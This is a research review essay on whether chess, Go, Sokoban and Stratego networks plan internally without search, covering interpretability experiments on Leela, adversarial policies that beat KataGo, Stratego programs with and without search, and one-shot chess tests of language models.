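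Under the definition in the opening section, representing two lines and choosing between them might already count as internal search, though a very limited kind. Cruz required the network to predict one particular reply in each line, so the experiment could not test whether it compares several replies and assumes the most damaging one, which is what distinguishes minimax from averaging.

The evidence is also thin. The published patching results cover four types of puzzle, with 36 to 111 examples each, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. The puzzles were chosen because the network is undecided on them, so they provide little evidence about positions where it strongly prefers one move.

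### Separate scores or a search

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines which parts of Leela's BT4 network support each candidate move. The researchers approximated every layer with a version whose output is the sum of a few *features* from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognizable fact, such as an enemy knight standing on a square. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. They call these features and the connections between them a *reasoning pathway*.

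They measured overlap as the number of features that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. An overlap of 7.05% means the two sets of 100 share about 13 features.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Approximate number of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions from real games | 7.05% | 13 |
| One clear favourite | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves close in probability | 8.39% | 15 |
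| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways also have little influence on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing one feature changed the later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8%. The paper calls this parallel reasoning.

Separate pathways are compatible with search, since a search program also examines different moves separately. But they're just as compatible with a network that gives every move its own score and plays the highest, without representing any future position. A search differs in that what it finds on one line affects what it does with the others. In Monte Carlo tree search, for example, finding a strong reply to one move shifts later simulations to another. The mean effect of 1.8% between pathways gives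 little sign of such influence, at least in positions with a clear favourite.

The network's design explains part of the separation. Because Leela scores each move from only two squares, the pathways of moves with different squares have to diverge by the last layer. Pathways overlap more for moves that start from the same square, which fits this explanation. The researchers describe the parallel behaviour as consistent with how the network produces its output.

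One of their examples shows what can go wrong when nothing forces the network to compare lines. White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. An explicit search one move deep would find the checkmate.

The network has the relevant information. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and when the researchers strongly suppressed the features that represent this support, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. They also copied a feature for "defended by an enemy rook" onto h7, where it was false, and the probability fell to 9.3%. So the move's probability depends on whether the mate works, but the network did not rank the move first even though the mate does work.

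Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. According to the researchers, the network then treats White's queen on h3 as unprotected and gives more probability to moving it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other queen move should also have benefited, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.6%. The mating move's raw score rose by 1.55, while the pawn capture's fell by 4.55 and the other queen move's fell by 3.37, so the mate ranked first mainly because its competitors' scores dropped.

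The researchers selected this single position for a case study, so we can't infer from it how often the network misjudges a mate in one. But it is evidence against the idea that the network reliably compares where its candidate moves lead.

### A clearer case of planning, without an opponent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a DRC agent, a network that learned to play Sokoban. *Model-free* means that the agent has no explicit model of the game to simulate the results of its actions.

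The researchers proposed a set of concepts that would be useful for planning and tested whether the agent had learned and used them. They used the agent's internal representations of these concepts to read its plans for pushing boxes to their targets. They could also steer the agent's behaviour by altering these plans inside the network.

This intervention makes the case clearer than the one for Leela, because changing the plan changed the Sokoban network's behaviour. Jenner had no such result. Patching and ablation in Leela mostly show that damaging the information about a future move makes the network worse at finding the present one. Sandmann and colleagues cite the Sokoban work together with a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues on a recurrent Sokoban network, and describe both as showing that the planning components affect the network's output.

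A recurrent network can also develop a plan over more steps than Leela's 15 layers allow. The Sokoban results therefore show that ordinary training can produce internal planning, but not that a chess network can plan in a single forward pass.

The more important difference is that Sokoban has no opponent. The boxes stay where the player leaves them, so a sequence of pushes that works in the plan will work in the maze, and the planner needs to find only one. In the small game tree from the opening section, a planner of this kind would choose A and predict a value of 0.9, because it would not have been trained to account for Black choosing the reply. Planning against an opponent means finding a move that works against every reply, which the Sokoban experiments don't test.

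### Playing strength at every layer

In the Sokoban agent, changing the plan changed the action. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network can contain a correct continuation that doesn't determine its move.

Their method, the *logit lens*, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped partway. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every square. The researchers set the contributions of all layers after a chosen point to zero and passed the resulting numbers to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. They did this for T82, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and had the resulting players compete against each other. The players' ratings use the same scale as those in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues.

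| Network read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 11, and then increases by more than 1,100 points in the last three layers. L12H12, the head most closely linked to look-ahead, is in the first of those three. This is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the late improvement, but these layers also do many other things.

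The ratings probably understate what the middle layers contain. The output stage was trained on the last layer's activations, so it may be unable to decode a good plan that an earlier layer stores in a different form. The rating of 1082 after layer 10 therefore measures how well the output stage can use that layer's activations.

The ranking of moves also changes a great deal between the input and the output. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving mate with a rook on h6, almost a mirror image of the sacrifice on g6 in the look-ahead experiments. At the input, the network favours queen moves. Captures lead in the early layers, a losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, and the rook move to h6 leads at layer 12 with 51.7%. The knight sacrifice reaches 49.2% at layer 13 and 87.5% at the output.

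The network assigns probabilities to all the moves at every layer, and the changes between layers could simply reflect new considerations entering the scores, even though they look a little like a search that tries one candidate after another and rejects the bad ones. Sandmann and colleagues describe the sequence as a progression through chess heuristics of increasing complexity, and they interpret the rook move at layer 12 as a positional idea. That move is also the third move of the solution, so the readout might instead reflect the network's representation of a future move.

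### Correct moves that disappear

In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the complete network solves 88.6%. The published percentages imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles it fails were solved at some earlier layer.

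Some of this could be luck, because reading the network at 15 earlier points gives the correct move many chances to rank first briefly by accident. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the attention part of the final layer. It lost its lead only in the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, so these were not brief leads in the early layers.

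The researchers repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern as on solved ones. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

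Showing that look-ahead produced the correct choice is harder. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the single connection in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles. When they instead cut all of the head's other connections, it lost first place in 9.8%. Cutting both that single connection and the corresponding one in a second head, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4%.

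Sandmann and colleagues treat these as lower bounds because the same information can travel by other routes. Even so, in more than half of the puzzles, the experiment does not show that the correct choice depended on look-ahead. Their claim that the network computes the solution and then overrides it is therefore well supported for a large minority of cases and plausible for the rest.

### What the value output misses

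Leela's value output gives further evidence about whether the network compares moves. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move, it output a mean winning probability of 75.6%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated that position above the one after its preferred move. Yet for the original position, it output a winning probability of only 21.6%.

A program that looked one move ahead and took the best result would carry the 75.6% back to the original position. The network's estimate is close to a weighted average instead. If *V* is the winning probability, π(*m*) the policy's probability for move *m*, and *s* with subscript *m* the position after it, then approximately

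$$V(s)\approx\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues use this formula to check whether the policy and value outputs agree, and they do. The match also suggests that the value output averages over the moves the policy is likely to play, including its mistakes, rather than choosing the best available move.

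It also means that a very small explicit search would help. The player by Ruoss and colleagues that evaluates the position after every legal move can use the 75.6%, but a single forward pass from the original position apparently makes little use of it.

### A late preference for safe moves

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% include a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. The network replaces 68.3% of them with a quiet move, which is neither a check nor a capture. About 46% of the forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

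Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used terms from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king and the threats made by the opponent. For each term *c*, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

π_ℓ is the policy read after layer ℓ. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The last layers gave more weight to moves that reduce the opponent's threats and protect the player's own king.

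The researchers then tried to counteract this shift. They calculated which direction in the activations would reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, and added a change in that direction after layer 13. They kept the same setting and tested it on forgotten puzzles not used to choose it. The network found the correct move in 71.7% of them. On the general set, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

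The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't prove that this preference suppressed the correct move in each recovered puzzle. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the change does more than restore lost solutions. Chess puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary positions do, so anything that makes a network bolder is likely to improve its puzzle score. The puzzle results don't show whether the bolder network would win more games.

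The researchers also checked whether their safety terms merely identify captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that distinguish these moves do tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the term for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this relationship predicts.

### Why a found solution may not decide the move

Leela's training target does not explain why the network dropped these solutions. The network learns to predict how often a tree search would visit each move, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether it favoured quieter moves. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

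The puzzle positions most likely never appeared in training. The general formula for amortization implies that training reduces the average error over the positions that do come up, and in most of those a cautious move may well be better than a sacrifice. A shift towards safer moves in the late layers can therefore reduce the training error while making the network worse on rare positions. The last layer helps on solved puzzles, but on 77.5% of the forgotten ones, stopping one layer earlier would have brought the policy closer to the training target.

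The network can find a solution and still not play it because look-ahead is only one influence on a move's score. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gives the correct first move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the look-ahead connection in L12H12 reduces this to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore makes the correct move considerably more likely here, but other parts of the network favour different moves more strongly.

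Leela's explicit tree search scores checkmates exactly, without using the network, and passes the result back through the moves that led there. With enough simulations, the evidence for a forced mate outweighs any initial preference for a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles given enough time, although it needs more search than it would if its initial move preferences came from layer 13.

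For this reason, finding a future move inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will play, and a wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead. Leela often missed the solutions to p.b.'s chess compositions or gave them a low chance of winning. These failures are weaker evidence against look-ahead than they first seemed, but they are still evidence that look-ahead doesn't reliably control the result.

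Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks of different sizes, but they tested the causes in only one. They did not identify the exact mechanism behind the preference for safety, and the Stockfish terms only approximate what the network represents. The BT4 case is consistent with their account, because that network also ranked another move above an immediate mate, and the researchers attributed this to an excessive emphasis on defence.

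## Unfamiliar positions and opponents who look for weaknesses

The safer moves that Leela's last layers favour probably help in most games and do harm only in rare positions. Such a weakness barely affects a rating, which measures average strength over the positions and opponents a player usually meets. Accuracy on positions unlike the training data is a stricter standard. The strictest of the three is the worst result the player can suffer against someone who has studied it and steers the game towards its mistakes. A player without search must meet this last standard for the argument for doing without search to hold, because the argument's third premise is that opponents cannot systematically exploit the errors that remain after training.

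### Measuring the worst case

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always answers with paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, a gain of 0.1 per round. Always choosing rock would break even, and always choosing scissors would lose 0.1. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is 0.1. In general, for a strategy π,

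$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)-v$$

where *u* is the average payoff that a rival strategy π′ earns against π, and *v* is what the rival would earn if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is 0.

This player breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, as would a perfect player or someone who always plays rock. Games against random opponents therefore can't distinguish these players, however many are played, even though always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

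Nobody can calculate the best strategy against a strong chess or Go program, but researchers can train an attacker and use its win rate to set a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the players alternate colours, a perfect program would hold any attacker to at most 50%. An attacker that wins 97% of its games therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5. A failed attack proves much less, since a better attacker may exist.

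In games like chess, only a perfect player could safely play the same way every time. Anyone who beats an imperfect player that does this can win again by repeating the same moves. DeepMind's chess network is deterministic, so in principle an opponent could replay any game it lost, with the same colour, and beat it again.

### Chess positions outside the training data

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* examined how a searchless network handles positions it can't have seen in training. The network has about 270 million parameters and picks a move in a single forward pass. It was trained on the best moves in ChessBench, which came from Stockfish 16, and the newer Stockfish 17 was used only to evaluate the results. Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, those in which a player had either more pieces of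 some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed and on stranger ones, such as those from Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The most extreme boards were artificial, with a black king facing a white king, two to four rooks and up to fifteen knights. Nothing stopped the network from choosing an illegal move.

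| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
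| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network still played legal moves in almost all positions. It couldn't have done this by only memorizing whole boards, so it must apply what it learned about each piece to new arrangements. On puzzles of the removed kinds, all of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king. It failed in only 4 of the 342 puzzles with such a piece. Whether a pinned piece can legally move depends on what the opponent could capture next, as well as on how the piece moves.

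The quality of the moves is harder to judge. Agreement with Stockfish hardly changed on puzzles but fell by almost half on game positions with unusual pieces. The researchers point out that agreement is easier on puzzles because each has only one good move. A player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves, so choosing a different one from Stockfish is not necessarily a mistake. At the start of a Chess960 game, however, there are so few sensible moves that some agreement is expected by chance. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of those positions, but the researchers count only about 12 moves that either player would seriously consider, and a random choice among those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

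On the boards full of knights, the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8% of the time. Such a board may offer 70 or more legal moves, so choosing at random would do about as well. The network still mostly moved the pieces correctly, but apparently could not distinguish good moves from bad ones.

Whole games are a better test of whether the network's moves work. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games between each pair of players. It was rated about 105 points above the average of its opponents in standard chess and about 130 points below in Chess960. Under the Elo formula, its expected score against an average opponent fell from 65% to 32%. The network did worse in Chess960 even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, which spared the network from having to play the opening.

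On Lichess, where it played people and bots, the same network had nearly equal ratings in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). The researchers suspect that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, and so play worse in Chess960 too. Stockfish searches the same way from any position. A rating can therefore hide a weakness that the network shares with its opponents, but that an opponent that searches would expose.

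The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It chose legal moves 96% of the time but finished last, behind even the weakest engine. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and, judging by the paper's table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it looks for checkmate, which is impossible against a player with no king, so the researchers used a version with built-in support for variants. A search engine needs the right rules and the right goal, but a programmer can supply both without retraining a network on millions of games.

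This player was much weaker than DeepMind's main network, solving 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish compared with the main network's 95.4%, so a stronger network's judgement might decline less on unfamiliar boards. Still, the results indirectly weaken the case for premise 3. If a player's judgement declines on unfamiliar boards while its opponent's does not, the opponent has a reason to seek such boards. The tests do not show whether an opponent could reach them from the normal starting position.

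### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for such positions. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and normally combines its network with tree search. Even without search, the network they attacked was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players.

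The attacker also learned by playing, but always against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of playing like it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. It first played against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its results improved.

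The first attack made KataGo pass too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it. KataGo passed before removing some doomed stones, and the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack exploits a scoring technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

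The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A person can see the danger and save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

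This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

So premise 3 is false for this network. Its errors are rare in ordinary play, but an opponent can cause one in practically every game. The network had little chance to learn to avoid them because both sides in self-play have the same blind spot. Neither tries to trap the other's ring, so the training data contain few examples of the danger.

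### Whether more search removes the weakness

The same attacker won less often as KataGo searched more, but the decline was slow. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes KataGo far stronger than any person. It won 82% at one million simulations and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten points.

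The fall from 97.3% to 72% is about 460 Elo points. KataGo's search doubled about eleven times between those settings, so it gained roughly 40 points per doubling. If that rate continued, KataGo would need four more doublings to win half its games. Ten million simulations already take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so four more doublings would take more than sixteen hours per move.

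The search improves so slowly because it relies on the same network. At the end of each simulation, the network estimates who is winning. If it wrongly rates the ring as safe, nothing directs the search toward moves that would save it. The error disappears only when the search reaches the capture, or a position so close to it that the network evaluates it correctly. By then it may be too late to save the stones. Unlimited search would remove the weakness in principle, but no practical amount has done so.

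KataGo's developer tried to remove this weakness by starting a small share of self-play training games from cyclic positions, beginning in December 2022. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. New versions of the network soon handled the original attacker well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

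They also built their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The results below show how often various attackers won and how that changed when the defending program searched more.

| Program under attack | Attacker's wins, smaller search | Attacker's wins, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 simulations | 27% at 65,536 |
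| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of defence, against the last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of defence, against a newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

In the last row, eight times as much search nearly stopped the attack from working. Search also helped considerably against another new attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. However, against the strongest cyclic attackers, the defender still lost between a quarter and slightly more than half of its games, even with 65,536 simulations per move.

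More search therefore nearly stops some attacks but only lowers the success rate of others. It does not correct an evaluation that is wrong along the whole line of play. Most of the attackers in the table used only 5% to 13% as much computation as had gone into training the program they beat. The last attacker in the nine-round series used 26%.

Training against attacks made the program harder to trick but weaker at ordinary Go. After nine rounds of this training, it lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 simulations, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

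KataGo's convolutional design might also have caused the weakness, because a network that passes information only between neighbours may fail to recognize a large ring as one connected group. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a transformer from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly top human level with a large search, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 simulations per move. Training that attacker took several times as much computation as training the transformer. But the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games against it, so the two kinds of network share at least part of the weakness.

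*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports more success with a mixture of convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. The network also predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 80% of the time, up from 59%. But the attack test used an existing attacker, and KataGo's later versions also did well against the attacker they had trained to resist. The paper leaves other kinds of attack to future research, so the improvement may not hold against a new attacker trained against this network.

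Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and these attacks did not target chess programs. An earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues on a Go-playing copy of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Until someone attacks a searchless chess network in the same way, premise 3 remains unproven for such networks, whatever their rating.

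### Stratego without search

Every position in chess and Go has a best move, but in games where players hide information, the best strategy is often to choose moves at random with set probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors. In these games, a player who always makes the most promising move reveals information to the opponent.

In the board game Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. The highest piece, the 10, can safely chase an 8. If a player chased only with the 10, opponents would always know which piece was coming. A player can gain by sometimes bluffing with a weak piece, but only if the 10 chases often enough to make the threat believable. The value of a move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces in the same place, which can't be determined by searching only future moves from the visible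 position.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe DeepNash, a DeepMind program that plays Stratego without search, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They judged existing search methods impractical because each player can arrange the pieces in about 10^33 ways. DeepNash instead learned, by playing against itself, to approach an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

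Ordinary self-play can go round in circles here. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the opponent to favour paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. DeepNash avoids this by changing the reward during training. If player *i* chooses move *a* with probability π, and a fixed reference strategy would choose it with probability ρ, the new reward is

$$r_i'=r_i-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

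where −*i* denotes the opponent and η sets the strength of the change. A player now pays a penalty for making a move more often than the reference would, and receives a bonus when the opponent does so. This stops the circling, and play settles at a stable point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Both start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time. With η at 0.2, the matching player chooses heads 89.6% of the time at the first stable point, and the opponent 26.3%. Further rounds bring both closer to the equilibrium of 50%.

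Mathematicians have proved that this method converges on an equilibrium in small games. In Stratego, calculating the best reply to DeepNash is infeasible, so the claim that it comes close to an equilibrium is based on its results. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, ranking third on the site, and at least 97% of its games against eight older programs. Besides the network, the finished program uses rules that remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

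These results show little about the worst case. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Sokota and colleagues built a competing program, but that record supports their criticism. DeepNash is good evidence that a network without search can learn to mix its play and bluff well, but only weak evidence for premise 3.

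### Stratego with search

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns by self-play, and trained for less than $8,000. By their estimate, DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which makes search possible without considering every arrangement. Before each move, the program

1. samples plausible sets of hidden pieces,
2. plays out each candidate move for up to 40 moves, with its own network choosing for both sides,
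3. estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and
4. shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates that did well, then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to study its play, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. These conditions make the match a much better test of resistance to exploitation than the games on Gravon.

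Search raised the Stratego program's rating by only 123 points, from 2095 for the network alone to 2218, while using about 300 times as much computation per move. By comparison, Leela gained 566 points in chess from 400 simulations. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego because chance can compress the differences between players. Their search is also limited by design, since it makes just one adjustment to the network's probabilities.

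When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's original choices, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The simulations assume that the opponent plays like the network itself, so without the penalty the search finds moves that exploit patterns in the network's play but fail against other opponents. In games with hidden information, search can therefore make a player weaker, which did not happen in any of the chess comparisons.

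The strongest support for premise 3 comes from Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side. Because the second network wasn't ready, Sokota and colleagues first tested the policy network without search, playing 50 games against each of three of the world's four top-ranked players. The players knew that the network would not adapt.

| Opponent | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
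| Hangg, ranked fourth | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Crot, ranked third | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Niemeijer, ranked first | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Niemeijer, second series | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Without search, the network scored 64% over 150 games. Its narrow win over Niemeijer and the improvement in the second series could both be luck, although by the second series he had had 50 games to learn its style. Randomness gives this network a protection that DeepMind's chess network lacks, because an opponent who repeats a winning line can't count on the same replies.

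A similar result comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer policy by self-play, with only wins and losses as its reward. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The longer match gave one of them 256 games to find a weakness.

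Search can also reach this level in games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays a version of chess in which much of the opponent's position is invisible. Obscuro relies on search and beat the world's best players. So both trained policies and search can defeat human experts in these games, even when the experts know what they are facing.

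But people are not very good at finding such programs' weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against it, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited its blind spot for rings. An attacker trained against the Barrage network for thousands of games would be a much harder test than 150 games against people.

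## Language models choosing chess moves without written reasoning

Most of the strong players without search learned either from an engine's evaluations or from millions of games against themselves. Language models learn mainly by predicting ordinary text, including some records of chess games. If they can also pick good moves immediately, that supports premise 4 of the argument for doing without search, that the ability can arise without a teacher that searches. Many language models now reason at length before they answer, so this has to be tested carefully.

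### Conditions for a one-shot test

A chat product may hide a model's reasoning, so a model asked for "only the move" may still reason before it answers. A valid test needs a model without this reasoning, or a setting that turns it off. The number of tokens the model generates is a useful check, since a move needs only a few.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write each move as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its target square and a marker for special cases such as check. The model generates each token in a separate forward pass, so it chooses the piece before the target square. This gives the model slightly more computation than Leela's policy network, which scores every move in one pass, but the model writes nothing about future positions.

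The model should also get only one attempt. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model with extra training on chess games, puzzles and websites. On 600 positions from 300 checkmate puzzles, it found a correct move 27.9% of the time, or 58.7% when any of ten attempts could count. In another of Tang's set-ups, a chess engine rejects bad moves and the model tries again. With this help, RedPajama, the general model from which ChessGPT was made, went from 1.2% to 21.2%. The engine is doing the search in this set-up, though it may be a sensible way to build a chess assistant.

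Illegal moves have to count as failures. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, compare the move a model chooses with the average legal move:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Q_i(\text{chosen})-\bar Q_i}{\bar Q_i}$$

Here *Q* is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a move, the bar marks the average over all legal moves, and an illegal move gets a *Q* of 0. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answering without reasoning, had an advantage of only 5.7% because 26% of its moves were illegal. Excluding illegal moves would raise the figure to about 43% and make the model look like a decent player.

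Listing the legal moves in the prompt nearly eliminates illegal moves, but it also means the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal. With the list, 98.7% of GPT-4.1's moves were legal, yet the share among Stockfish's top three fell from 28.7% to 25.0%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that share rose from 17.9% to 22.5%.

### A game record and a board description

A prompt can present the position as a record of the moves so far or as a description of the board. The usual description, FEN, is a line of text much like the one DeepMind's chess transformer takes as input.

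A game record resembles text the model saw in training, so the model can continue it. The record also contains the history needed to recognize a repeated position. But the model has to track where every piece has gone, and because it was trained to predict text, it may also match the quality of the play so far, continuing a record full of blunders with another blunder.

A model given a board description doesn't have to track moves, but it has to work out the board's geometry from a line of characters, and it has no familiar sequence of moves to continue. Success with a move list therefore doesn't guarantee success with a board description, or vice versa.

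Liu and colleagues tested both formats on the same 1,000 positions. They ran the first four models in the table without a separate reasoning stage, so any reasoning had to appear in the answer itself. The other four reason before they answer. Each entry is the share of a model's moves that were legal when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

| Model | Board, reasoning forbidden | Board, reasoning allowed | Game record, reasoning allowed |
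|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
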